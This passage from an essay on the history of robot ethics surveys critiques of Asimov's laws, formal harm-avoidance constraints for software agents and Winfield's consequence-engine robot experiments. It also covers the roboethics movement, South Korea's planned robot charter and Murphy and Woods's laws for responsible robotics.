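Asimov had made a similar joke in "Risk" (1955), in which an angry engineer recites the three laws he thinks the company's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, lives by. She must protect the robot with all her might, then hold the company's interests holy, and then give passing consideration to a human being. Like Langford's laws, these put property first, but they are an insult to one employee, while Langford's are a specification for the robots themselves.

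### Sawyer's argument that nobody will pay for a First Law

The Canadian science-fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer made Langford's point seriously. Readers of one of his novels kept asking about the Three Laws, which they thought were guiding research on artificial intelligence. Sawyer (1991) replied in *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* that the laws were not guiding this research, and he doubted that they ever would.

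Part of the argument is that real machines improve by small steps, with no obvious step at which to add a First Law, whereas Asimov's robots arrive complete, so their makers can give all of them the same laws from the start. Sawyer's example is Eliza, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist and had nothing to stop it from reopening a user's old emotional wounds. Even if Eliza was too primitive to do real damage, somebody has to decide which programs need safeguards, and Sawyer asks who that would be. In Cory Doctorow's story "I, Robot", the answer is a police state that controls all new technology, the only setting in which Doctorow found it realistic that every robot would obey a rule as strict as the Three Laws.

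The rest of Sawyer's argument is about money. Sawyer points out that the military funds a large share of robotics research to find ways of harming the enemy, so it would hardly pay for a robot that refused. Commercial buyers also have reasons to avoid a First Law. Sawyer counts the loss of a job as harm in Asimov's sense, so a robot that obeyed the law could never replace a worker, even though many factories buy robots to do that. Sawyer adds that businesses are notoriously uninterested in fundamental safeguards, and names the tobacco, car and nuclear industries. Each, in Sawyer's words, "has resisted externally imposed safeguards", and none has accepted an absolute ban on causing harm.

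These examples partly undercut Sawyer's argument, because governments imposed safeguards on all three industries despite their resistance. Car makers fit seat belts, nuclear operators need licences and cigarette packets carry health warnings. The law required particular precautions that an inspector could check, rather than an absolute ban on harm, which none of these industries accepted. Sawyer shows that companies are unlikely to adopt a First Law voluntarily, but not that they will sell robots without safeguards whatever the law requires.

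Lawsuits can put pressure on makers too. Sawyer (2007), in the *Science* editorial *Robot Ethics*, mentions that a Michigan jury awarded $10 million to the family of the first person killed by a robot, in a 1979 accident. It was the state's largest personal-injury award at the time. The award gave makers a reason to change their robots, though it doesn't show that they did, and the jury could make it without robots being able to understand harm.

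The editorial is also more cautious about the military than the essay. Governments in South Korea, Japan and Europe were by then working on ethical guidelines for robots, but the United States was not. Sawyer suggests only that this "may be" because so many American robots are built to harm people.

The counter-argument from law and liability is much weaker for those robots. A factory doesn't want its machines to kill anyone, so a death there is evidence that something went wrong, and a court can ask who should have prevented it. The family of an intruder shot by Langford's guard robot would have to argue that the government had no right to give it that job, because they couldn't argue that it had malfunctioned.

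## Attempts to build the First Law into machines, 1993 to 2018

Sawyer doubted that anyone would pay for a robot with a First Law. Over the next few years, computer scientists began asking whether it was possible to build one.

### Clarke's verdict on the stories

In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), Roger Clarke, an information technology consultant in Canberra, read Asimov's fiction as a long thought experiment in engineering and concluded that a set of rules could not ensure that robots behaved safely. The paper appeared in two parts in *Computer*, a magazine for computing professionals.

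Much of the analysis sorts the stories' failures by cause, such as vague words, missing information and deadlock between laws. Clarke also added problems of his own. A man could try to make a robot hurt somebody by threatening to kill himself if it refused. A burglar could neutralise a robot guard by ordering it to wait, unless the laws stayed active while it waited. Asimov doesn't seem to have considered whether they would. The First Law also doesn't provide for a lone terrorist who threatens a crowd, since the robot may neither hurt the terrorist nor stand by.

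Clarke also worried about maintenance, because human values change while old robots stay in service. If a robot's values are scattered across its software rather than kept in one replaceable part, a later generation may struggle to change them.

To explain how Asimov's robots behave, Clarke had to add several laws that the stories only imply:

- A robot may not act unless its actions are subject to the laws. Clarke called this the Meta-Law.
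- It must obey higher-ranking robots, and protect them ahead of itself.
- It must perform its programmed duties unless a higher law forbids it.
- It may not help to design or make a robot that the laws don't govern.

The Meta-Law would require part of the robot to check whether the rest still follows the laws and shut it down if not. Clarke suspected that this might strain logic as well as technology. The longer list also has more words to interpret and more ways for laws to conflict. Clarke took the need for it as a warning that people who tried to agree on a real set of laws would probably end up with "fuzzy generalities" that no programmer could use.

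Clarke's conclusion that rules cannot reliably constrain robots goes further than his evidence, which comes from stories about only one set of laws. His article also makes a better argument that doesn't depend on fiction. A robot can apply a rule only through its own senses and reasoning, so one that knows no first aid could obey the First Law, drag an accident victim out of the road and sever the victim's spinal cord. Clarke suggested using the laws as guidelines for the people who design, test and maintain robots, and wanted legislators to settle in advance who would be liable for harm.

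### A First Law for file systems

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, were more hopeful. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), they tried to write part of the law in logic that a program could check. They wrote mainly about the "softbot", or software robot, which acts by giving commands to a computer. A softbot moves nothing, so it doesn't meet ISO's definition of a robot, and Weld and Etzioni admitted that "The First Law of Agenthood" might have been a better title.

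Weld and Etzioni imagined telling a softbot, or software agent, to bring disk use below 90 per cent, which it does by deleting irreplaceable documents. They also imagined a construction robot that fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. Both machines work properly and follow their instructions, but they cause damage that the instructions did not forbid.

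The softbot uses classical planning to choose its commands. It represents the world as a list of facts and stores which facts each action requires and which it changes. It works backward from the goal, searching for an action that would achieve it, then for actions that would make that one possible, until it reaches facts that are already true. An action chosen for one effect may have others. Planners of the time already checked whether one step in a plan would interfere with another, and Weld and Etzioni extended this check to side effects that a person might mind.

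They considered giving the agent a score for every state of the world instead, so that it could look for the least harmful plan. In the worst case, it would have to examine every possible plan to find the best one, whereas an agent with constraints can stop at the first plan that breaks none of them.

Their stronger constraint is called "dont-disturb". Let *W*₀ be the world before the plan starts and *W*ⱼ the world after action number *j*. A plan of *n* actions satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every instance of the condition *C* and every *j* from 1 to *n*:

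if *C* is true in *W*₀, then *C* is true in *W*ⱼ.

Anything on the protected list that was true at the start must therefore stay true after every step. The agent need not repair what was already wrong. If *C* requires private files to be unreadable and one is already open to everyone, the agent may leave it open. Dont-disturb constraints can never contradict one another, because an agent can satisfy all of them by doing nothing. Since an inactive agent would count as perfectly safe, the definition covers only the half of the First Law that forbids causing harm.

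### Deleting the thesis

Here is an example of the same kind as theirs, with invented files. A disk holds 1,000 megabytes and 940 are in use, so the softbot must free more than 40. It could delete a 60-megabyte thesis, which has no backup, or 50 megabytes of survey data already copied to tape. The user has set one constraint, which Weld and Etzioni also use:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file))

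The symbol ∨ means "or", so every file *f* must be on tape or still exist. The planner can delete the survey data, which is also on tape. Deleting the thesis would violate the condition because the thesis has no tape copy, so the planner must try one of four repairs before adding that deletion to the plan.

| Repair | When it is available | Deleting the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | No, the thesis exists |
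| Confront | The effect happens only under a condition that the planner can prevent | No, deletion always removes the file |
| Evade | The planner can keep the constraint true in another way | Yes, copy the thesis to tape first |
| Refuse | Always | Drop the deletion and try something else |

If the tape drive works, the softbot archives the thesis and then deletes it. If the drive is broken, it deletes the survey data instead. If there were no survey data either, it would have to refuse the user's order, because dont-disturb outranks the goal just as Asimov's First Law outranks the Second.

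Checking a new action against a constraint takes little computing time, which grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Ruling out unsafe steps can speed up the search for a plan, but it can also make the search much longer or even endless.

But the softbot could also overwrite the thesis with a blank page. This would free the space and leave a file with the right name, so the constraint would hold. A careful user would add a condition about the file's contents, and perhaps another about whether the tape copy is current. The logic contains no definition of harm, so it protects only the conditions that someone has listed, as they are worded.

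Weld and Etzioni's weaker constraint, "restore", requires a softbot to tidy up after itself. It has to hold only when the plan ends, and the user's goal overrides it if the two conflict. A softbot may decompress old mail to search it, for example, if it compresses the mail again afterwards. The planner first works out how to reach the goal, then adds the cleanup, abandoning any that proves impossible. It can therefore choose a messy method when a clean one was available. Weld and Etzioni hadn't met this problem in the cases they tried, where most actions were easy to reverse.

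They acknowledged that some tasks use things up for good, and that they had no efficient way to make an agent use as little as possible. The inaction clause gave them more trouble. They could extend their constraints to other people's actions, but the agent wouldn't know what those people were trying to do, and might tidy away work that someone was still doing. It might also turn down useful jobs to spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

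The method also assumes that the agent knows every relevant fact at the start, that its actions always have the expected effects, and that nobody else changes anything. These assumptions nearly hold for a file system when few others are using it, but they are false on the highway with the pothole, where the people who need protecting are driving past.

### A robot that simulates the next ten seconds

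The roboticist Alan Winfield thought until 2014 that a robot couldn't choose its actions by ethical rules. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, recalls changing his mind after thinking about a pedestrian who is about to walk into a hole in the pavement. A bystander who steps in needs both goodwill and the ability to predict where the pedestrian is going. Robots could already do something like this prediction, because engineers routinely test robot software in simulators. Winfield proposed letting the robot run a simulator of itself and its surroundings while it moved.

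Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built this "consequence engine" for a small wheeled robot, which they named A after Asimov. Every half second, the engine simulates each action A could take next and estimates the danger to A and to anyone nearby. The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so each half second allows 300 seconds of simulation, enough to compare about 30 actions at 10 seconds each.

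The team explained the choice with a simplified case in which a person walks towards a hole and the robot has four options. Outcomes are scored from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide gently |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

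If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the person. A robot that protected only itself would stand still or turn left.

Taken literally, the rule would also make the robot go into the hole to prevent a stubbed toe, since any difference in the person's safety overrides the robot's own. But the working version added a pull towards the person only when the simulation showed imminent danger.

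A second robot, H, stood in for a human and drove towards a square "hole" that existed only in software and that H couldn't detect. An overhead tracking system gave robot A the position of everything, and a laptop ran the simulations. To save H, A drove into its path, and H's ordinary obstacle avoidance made it turn away.

On its own, A avoided the hole in every run. When H was in danger, A left its route, headed H off and then went on to its goal, also in every run. The team didn't report the number of runs in either trial. They then added H2, another stand-in, which started as far from the hole as H did. In 33 runs, A saved at least one of the two about 58 per cent of the time and both 9 per cent of the time, which works out at 16 runs with one rescue, three with two and 14 with none.

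### Why the robot dithered

In some of the failures, A had plenty of time to reach one of the two. Winfield describes a run in which A could easily have intercepted H2 but let both fall in.

The engine starts afresh every half second and keeps no record of its earlier choices. This helps when one robot is in danger, because each new simulation corrects the errors of the last as A gets closer. When two robots are in equal danger, neither rescue scores clearly better. Small changes in position can then make A switch back and forth between them, and both get nearer to the hole while A turns. Asimov's fictional robot Speedy circled a selenium pool because of a similar balance.

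The successes were due to luck. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected the danger to one of them first. Robot A then set off, and by the next cycle it was already well placed to continue.

The team decided against adding a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought such a rule should come from ethics, not engineering. This is reasonable if the rule would favour a child over an adult. But a robot that tossed a coin and kept to the result would favour nobody, and it would probably have saved one of the two far more often. Much of the trouble seems to have come from the robot not keeping to a choice, which is an engineering problem.

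The result with one robot in danger also needs caution, because H always turned away when A came close, whereas a person in a hurry might walk round A and into the hole. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, claimed only that "even minimally ethical robots could be useful", not that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

### All three laws on humanoid robots

The experiments with wheeled robots had tested only the First Law and some self-protection. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, added obedience and used NAOs, humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall. A separate "Ethical Layer" checks the options from the robot's ordinary controller before the robot acts. They took the idea of a separate layer from Ronald Arkin, who had proposed one for military robots.

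The arena had two marked places, A and B, and the experimenters could make either of them dangerous. About once a second, the layer predicted where both robots would end up under each option and gave each a safety score, where *d* is the final distance from the danger in metres:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

The score was 0.08 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 at 25 centimetres from it and 0.92 at 50 centimetres. In the preprint *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), the layer added the two robots' scores together if nobody had given an order and the human stand-in scored above 0.75. Otherwise it counted only the stand-in's score. It stepped in only if the scores of the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2.

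| Situation | What the robot did | Ranking tested |
|---|---|---|
| Heading for danger, no order | Went to the safe place instead | Self-protection when nothing outranks it |
| Ordered into danger | Went | Obedience over self-protection |
| Human heading for danger, no order | Blocked the human, going closer to the danger itself | Human safety over self-protection |
| Human heading for danger, robot ordered elsewhere | Blocked the human, then obeyed | Human safety over obedience |

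The robot behaved as Asimov's ranking requires in all four situations, each run five times. The preprint's robot obeyed orders without having a rule that valued obedience. When it had been given an order and the human was safe, every option got the same score, so the layer did not intervene and the robot went where it had been ordered to go. The 2017 version gave obedience its own score.

Vanderelst and Winfield then ran the same software with two humans walking towards two dangerous places. The robot went to the slower person, who was further from danger, although a sensible rescuer might go first to the closer one. Its makers hadn't foreseen this. The layer scores one action at a time, so it can't plan to stop one person and then the other. The formula may also have contributed, because it gives a person stopped a metre from danger nearly the maximum score and a person stopped at 30 centimetres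 only 0.62.

They concluded that engineers should verify such software before using it, as they do with other safety-critical code, and that a separate layer makes this easier. A separate layer does help, but verification also requires a statement of what the robot should do, and this robot's makers worked that out only after seeing it do something else.

### One changed line

A separate layer would also have addressed Clarke's worry about values scattered through a machine. Engineers could find the robot's values in one place and replace them, although anyone else with access to the code could do the same.

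In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), Vanderelst and Winfield tested this with a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two spots on the floor served as buttons, one right and one wrong, and the robot knew which was right but the human stand-in didn't. The robot could walk to either button, point to either one or do nothing. The researchers then changed the one line of code that calculates how desirable an outcome is.

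| Version | What it maximises | Human heads for the right button | Human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's result | Does nothing | Points to the right one |
| Competitive | Its own result | Goes to the right one itself | Goes to the right one itself |
| Aggressive | The human's result with a minus sign | Points to the wrong one | Does nothing |

The aggressive robot uses the same prediction of what the human will do and the same knowledge that she follows its advice to make her lose, although it gains nothing by cheating.

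The result follows almost directly from the design, since any machine that searches for the highest score will search for the lowest if someone reverses the sign. The experiment shows how little else has to change. An ordinary robot can be dangerous too, but an attacker who wanted it to mislead people would have to build a model of human behaviour from scratch, whereas the ethical robot already has one. Its ability to deceive was modest, though. The researchers had programmed the stand-in to go wherever the robot pointed, and a real player who lost twice would probably stop following its directions.

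Winfield had thought that the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but reconsidered in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018). A dishonest manufacturer could build in behaviour that exploits naive customers. A user or technician could choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. Winfield most feared that someone would hack the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars and turn the cars into weapons.

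In *The dark side of ethical robots*, Winfield described one technical defence, a server that would send each robot a cryptographic "ethics ticket" to switch on its ethical functions. A determined attacker could still steal the keys, so Winfield and Vanderelst looked to legislation and to holding people responsible. Their experiment shows only what an intruder could do with very little effort once inside a car, and doesn't measure how hard it would be to get into a well-protected one.

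### Objections to rule-following robots

Philosophers were already asking before these experiments whether a machine that follows such rules is doing ethics at all. Moor (2006), in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, distinguished four levels. Machines at the lowest level merely have ethical consequences. Implicit ethical agents, such as cash machines and autopilots, have safety or reliability designed into them. Explicit ethical agents represent ethical principles and reason about them. Full ethical agents are the highest level, and the only ones Winfield knows of are adult humans of sound mind. In Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor classed Asimov's robots as explicit agents and called a sophisticated robot of this kind futuristic.

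Winfield regards robot A as the first explicitly ethical robot, although Vanderelst and Winfield credit the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson with an earlier one. A sceptic could class A with the autopilot, since A compares danger ratings that its designers chose. Vanderelst and Winfield say that an explicitly ethical robot must be able to choose its actions and justify them. They designed a module to explain the robot's choices to people but didn't build it for these experiments, so the robot met only the first of these requirements.

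People can also easily read too much into a robot's good behaviour. *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, from CRASAR, a centre for search-and-rescue robots, quotes a roboticist who once heard a researcher tell the press that a robot met the First Law because it avoided people, when it was actually avoiding sources of heat.

The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper offered Winfield a narrower defence, which appears in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*. She argued that if consequences matter at all in ethics, a robot that predicts them is taking account of one kind of moral consideration, even if it cannot choose the right action all things considered. This seems about right for a machine that takes account only of a hole and some distances.

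The Andersons rejected Asimov's laws partly because the laws can conflict. For medical settings they proposed four duties instead, ranked differently from case to case: respect the patient's autonomy, prevent harm, promote welfare and share resources fairly. Vanderelst and Winfield replied that one could also re-rank Asimov's laws for each case, so the new list was no fundamental advance. That answers the complaint about conflict, but Asimov's laws include no duty to be fair or to respect a patient's refusal, and reordering them wouldn't add either.

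In *Asimov's “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics*, Anderson recommended starting with a program that advises people on ethics and leaves them to act, which avoids having to decide the machine's moral status. The computer scientist James Gips objected to the laws for a different reason. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, he called them "laws for slaves" and argued that we should want robots that behave more like equals, though few buyers of a lifting robot would agree, at least while it remains a tool.

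The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if the First Law requires a robot to minimise the chance that anyone comes to harm, the other laws never take effect, because almost any action changes that chance slightly. The humanoid robots avoided this problem because their layer treated anyone who scored above 0.75 as safe and ignored differences of 0.2 or less, which left room for orders and self-protection. But somebody had to choose how much danger to ignore. Vanderelst and Winfield set the shape of their safety curve arbitrarily and found that other values gave similar results. That was adequate for an experimental arena with two small tables, but a hospital would have to justify its choice of values to patients.

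The best reply to all these critics is to give the robot a narrower task. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that it may be hard to define a good person but should be easier to define a good driver. They borrow an example from the Andersons, in which a robot reminds a patient to take her medicine and she refuses. The robot accepts her refusal if the benefit of the drug and the harm of missing it are both below a set limit, and otherwise it keeps reminding her. A health worker or a database supplies the estimates of benefit and harm.

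A rule like this is short and testable, and it could be useful. The robot only does the arithmetic, and people still make the difficult decisions. The health worker judges how bad a missed dose would be, and whoever sets the limit decides how long a machine may keep reminding a competent adult.

### After the experiments

These robots remained laboratory demonstrations. In 2025 Winfield wrote that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use and probably wouldn't be for some years. Machine ethics continued as a small research field, and on 1 December 2026 the news site Robohub published a post about a tutorial on "Formal Ethical Agents and Robots". Other engineers have since tried giving written rules to the AI models that control robots.

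Two of the people who had tried to build the First Law into machines turned to rules for humans. Etzioni proposed new rules for AI, which Robohub's *Isaac Asimov's 3 laws of AI updated* compared with Asimov's. One of Etzioni's rules would make an AI system subject to the same laws as its human operator. Winfield later helped draft standards, and discussed new ones for ethics and transparency in Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026).

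## Roboethics becomes a field and addresses its rules to people, 2002 to 2017

Between Weld and Etzioni's softbot of 1994 and Winfield's wheeled robots of 2014, some roboticists came to think that what they needed most was rules for themselves. Gianmarco Veruggio, the president of a robotics association in Genoa called Scuola di Robotica, named this line of thought "roboethics". In *Roboethics Roadmap*, Veruggio (2006) dates the word to 2002 and its official debut to a symposium in Sanremo in early 2004. Veruggio and Operto (2010) recall in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics* that before the symposium, no encyclopedia contained the word and Google didn't find it.

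In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) wanted roboticists to consider the ethics of their work early, because nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had done so only after alarming events, when people in many countries wanted to halt their work or control it tightly. Roboethics could also borrow from older fields. Veruggio and Operto (2006), in *Roboethics*, place it beside computer ethics, information ethics and bioethics, with which it shares many sensitive topics.

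### Two days in Sanremo

The First International Symposium on Roboethics met at Villa Nobel on 30 and 31 January 2004. Scuola di Robotica organised it with a robotics laboratory in Pisa and a theological institute in Rome, and invited philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and roboticists. The speakers included Hirochika Inoue, a pioneer of Japanese humanoid robots, and Ronald Arkin, whose idea of a separate ethical layer Vanderelst and Winfield later adopted. Scuola di Robotica's closing report, *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), includes almost none of the participants' arguments, though it mentions the Italian president's telegram and the gala dinner at the casino.

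The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui sorted the participants' attitudes into three positions. Some considered their work strictly technical and thought they had no social or moral responsibility for it. Others cared about short-term questions of good and bad, such as whether robots should respect social conventions or how they could help elderly people. A third group thought about long-term questions, such as the gap between rich and poor countries, and wondered whether rich countries should develop robotics differently to make it more useful to poor ones.

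Veruggio adds that the short-term group's "good" and "bad" are relative, because they reflect the current values of industrialised countries. The people with long-term concerns implied the question of what robots are for but never asked it outright.

For a robot that lifts patients out of bed, someone who held the technical view would consider only the strength of its arms. Someone with short-term concerns would also ask whether the robot should warn the patient first, and someone with long-term concerns might ask why anyone was designing a machine that only wealthy care homes could buy. Veruggio doesn't say how many people at Sanremo held each view, which would be useful to know because a code of ethics has the least effect on engineers who think ethics is somebody else's job.

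At the meeting's closing round table, Kazuo Tanie, the president of the IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society, proposed a committee on the subject, and the society set one up that year. Henrik Christensen, who coordinated the European Robotics Research Network (EURON), proposed a workshop, which EURON later funded.

A few weeks after Sanremo, participants in a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, signed a World Robot Declaration. Its three main points are that "next-generation robots" will be partners to human beings, will help people physically and psychologically, and will contribute to a safe and peaceful society. A standards committee would class these as forecasts, since nobody could conform to them or break them.

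### What the Roadmap covered and left out

EURON's workshop met in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006, and more than 50 people from the sciences and humanities contributed to the resulting *Roboethics Roadmap*. They looked only about ten years ahead, so they could leave out robot consciousness, free will and emotions, and with them the question of whether people would owe robots the same respect and rights as human workers.

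The contributors also limited themselves to the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, and left aside any artificial ethics inside the machine. They hadn't agreed on what a robot is. Veruggio lists four views, which range from "nothing but machines" to a new species that will be morally better than its makers. The limit was workable probably in part because people who disagreed about this could still discuss what a manufacturer should do next year. The contributors also thought that human ethics had to come first, because nobody could put ethics into a robot's control system until roboethics had taken root in society.

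The EURON Roboethics Roadmap declined to issue a declaration of principles because nobody had authorized one. It listed 13 principles to follow, including human dignity, informed consent, privacy and responsibility towards the biosphere, but didn't rank them. It acknowledged that principles can contradict one another and that a code should help people reconcile them, but left that work to whoever wrote the code.

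Most of the practical content is in a survey of eight fields of robotics, with benefits, problems and recommendations for each. The table gives examples from six of the fields.

| Field | A problem | What the contributors recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | Nobody can fully predict their behaviour | Let operators limit a robot's autonomy; record what it does, as an aircraft's black box does; give it a serial number |
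| Factory robots | Workers lose their jobs | Welfare policies and training in new skills |
| Home robots | People may develop psychological problems | Monitor the mental health of lonely people in automated homes |
| Health care | A surgical robot may break down, with fatal results | Set up a joint committee with bioethicists; require high reliability |
| Military robots | It is unclear who is liable for misbehaviour or crimes | Public debate; working groups on international rules |
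| Robot toys | Children may confuse the natural with the artificial | Have psychologists monitor the effects |

The recommendations for humanoids are the most useful, because the contributors addressed them to standards committees and an engineer could carry them out. An inspector can check whether a robot has a serial number and a recorder. By contrast, "monitor the mental health of lonely people" doesn't specify who should monitor them or what to do if they get worse.

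Veruggio also writes that robotics, unlike other sciences, had not yet faced practical ethical cases or dramatic situations. This overlooks the worker whom a robot killed in Michigan in 1979. The reason may be that the contributors were thinking about companions, servants and soldiers, and saw a death in a factory as an ordinary industrial accident.

### South Korea promises a charter

In March 2007 South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy promised a Robot Ethics Charter, the kind of document EURON's contributors had felt unqualified to write. It would set guidelines for the producers and users of robots and, in the ministry's words, "the robots themselves". According to TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007), the ministry said it would finish the charter that year and would cover robot development, users' ethics, and standards for rebuilding and destroying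 robots.

News reports differed on who was writing the charter. BBC News' *Robotic age poses ethical dilemma* (2007) described a team of five that included futurists and a science-fiction writer. Industrial Robot's *Robots face the law in South Korea* (2007), a short item in a trade journal, described a task force of 12 scientists, doctors and psychologists who would publish the charter online in early June. It quoted Kim Dae-won, a professor at Myongji University, in the same words as Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots* (2007), dated 9 May, so its information may be two months newer than the BBC's. The ministry may have enlarged or replaced the team in between, though no report says so.

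The reports agree more closely on the charter's model. The New York Sun's *S. Korea Mulls Ethics Code For Robots* said the charter would probably follow Asimov's laws, and Industrial Robot reported that unnamed experts expected the same. In the journal's summary, robots would have to avoid attacking humans, obey them at all times and protect their own existence. The summary omits Asimov's ranking of the laws. Without that ranking, a robot ordered to attack a person would have to break either the rule against attacking humans or the rule to obey them.

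Veruggio welcomed the project but expected it to take a long time. In *Model behaviour*, he wrote that a charter should consist of answers, and that people in roboethics were still identifying the real questions.

### Kerr's doubts

Ian Kerr, who held a research chair in ethics, law and technology at the University of Ottawa, was more suspicious. *Minding The Machines* (Kerr, 2007), a newspaper column, begins with the idea of guidelines for the robots themselves. Kerr argues that even Asimov's laws are about robots and not for them, since their purpose is to constrain the people who build robots so that the machines stay servants. He considers the Korean charter almost certain to do the same.

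Kerr then asks how the charter would apply to a machine-gun sentry robot that Samsung had developed with government money to guard the border with North Korea. The robot could not do this job if it obeyed the First Law.

Kerr's main objection was that the Korean plan had little to do with ethics. The government wanted to create a world market for domestic robots because the markets for industrial and military ones were already saturated. It also expected a shortage of workers, since the country had the world's lowest birth rate, and hoped that robots would look after children and old people. Kerr thought that Koreans should first discuss whether a falling birth rate was a problem and, if so, whether robots were the right response. A Korean newspaper had suggested gender equality as the response instead, while one of the charter's drafters worried that people might treat androids as their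 wives.

A commercial motive doesn't make a rule bad. A government that hopes to sell robots for every home has good reason to keep them from hurting anyone, just as car makers profit from safe brakes. Kerr's argument is stronger as a criticism of what such a charter leaves out. Its drafters could write careful rules for a robot nursemaid without considering whether parents would rather have shorter working hours.

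### What became of the charter

Korean law does provide for the charter. A decree on intelligent robots, in the English version published by the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2024), has one article on the composition of a Robot Ethics Advisory Committee and another on the content of the charter. But the promised dates in 2007 seem to have passed without a charter coming into force. In 2011 a Korean professor of police and security studies was still arguing that the country needed to enact a Robot Ethics Charter and publicise it so that people would take the safe management of robots seriously.

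The law gives Kerr's suspicion some support. In the Act on intelligent robots, as published by the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2025), an early chapter covers plans for developing such robots and the next covers helping to distribute them. In the decree, the article just before the one on the charter covers recommending that people buy intelligent robots. The ethics advisers would be working within a programme to promote the industry.

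In August 2026 several Korean ministries jointly issued broader guidance, *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), a set of national ethics principles for artificial intelligence. The document addresses people and presents the principles as common values for everyone who develops or uses AI to uphold. The guidelines the ministry had promised nineteen years earlier were for "the robots themselves".

### Three laws for responsible humans

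In 2009 two American engineers, Robin Murphy and David Woods, rewrote Asimov's laws to apply to the people responsible for robots. Murphy worked on rescue robots, which involve both an operator and a victim under the rubble. On the website of CRASAR, Murphy explained that the mismatch between the robots and the people using them limited the robots in the field more than poor movement, communications and sensors did. Murphy had grown tired of students who hoped to fix this by designing robots that met the Three Laws, and drafted some alternatives one Saturday morning. Woods, an expert on how automation fails, thought it would be better to start over, but Murphy insisted on three laws that mirrored Asimov's, to make a point.

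Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) sets out the result, which amounts to this:

1. A human may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people who work with it, taken together, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy for its situation to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and without conflict with the other two laws.

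The law on deployment replaces "a robot may not injure" with a duty that a person can carry out before switching the machine on. It covers the whole working system, so a sound robot with an exhausted operator and a confusing screen would still not meet the standard. The word "highest" means that legal compliance isn't enough. Murphy and Woods wanted recorders, safety plans and checklists, and robots that stop or return when they lose their signal. They had found roboticists careless even about the law. In 1995, for example, a university team tried to send a self-driving car from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without all the necessary permissions, and officials stopped it in Kansas.

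The word "highest" is also the law's weak point, because a maker can always find a stricter standard somewhere. The law would have to name a standard before anyone could test for compliance.

Murphy and Woods replace Asimov's law of obedience with a law on roles. Asimov's robots take orders from any human being, but Murphy and Woods expected real robots to understand a limited set of orders from a limited number of people. A robot might ignore a hacker and politely ask a junior employee to have a superior confirm an instruction. David Langford's guard robot also obeys only authorised people, but it shoots everyone else. Murphy and Woods's law also covers how a robot treats strangers. A hospital robot that meets a visitor in a corridor should acknowledge the visitor in some way, as well as avoid a collision.

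Someone still has to define the roles. If a nurse tells the lifting robot to continue and the patient tells it to stop, the law requires the robot to respond to each according to their role, but it doesn't specify which instruction takes priority.

### The robot at the ledge

The law on self-protection is the most complicated. Woods explained it with the example of a robot approaching a ledge. The operator doesn't want it to drive off, "unless a human needs the robot to drive off the ledge". The robot must therefore be able both to stop by itself and to give up control.

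A robot can't simply wait for instructions, because they may arrive too late. Suppose a rescue robot moves at one metre per second and its camera shows a ledge two metres ahead. The picture takes half a second to reach the operator, who needs a second to react, and the command to stop takes another half-second to return. By then the robot is at the edge and hasn't begun to brake. Murphy and Woods compared this to making an astronaut on another planet ask mission control for permission to duck.

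The robot brakes first. It then has to tell the operator that it has stopped and why, and stay still while the operator takes over. If a survivor is lying just below and the drop is small, the operator may decide to send the robot over the edge. In a bad handover, the robot might not move when commanded, or it might switch off its protection without warning, leaving a tired operator unaware of the ledge.

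Murphy and Woods didn't think a human should always be able to overrule the machine. When a person has too little time to react, designers may have to let the machine keep control, as they do in aircraft that won't let a pilot override certain protections. They have to decide in advance which situations call for a handover, and whether control should pass to the person or to the machine.

This law is much closer to a specification than Asimov's Third Law. A laboratory could test it by driving the robot toward a ledge a hundred times, measuring where it stops and timing how long different operators take to gain control. Both this law and the law on roles still start with "a robot must" because they mirror Asimov's, but the duty falls on whoever builds the robot, since a machine without an edge sensor can't comply with a rule that requires one.

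### The British principles

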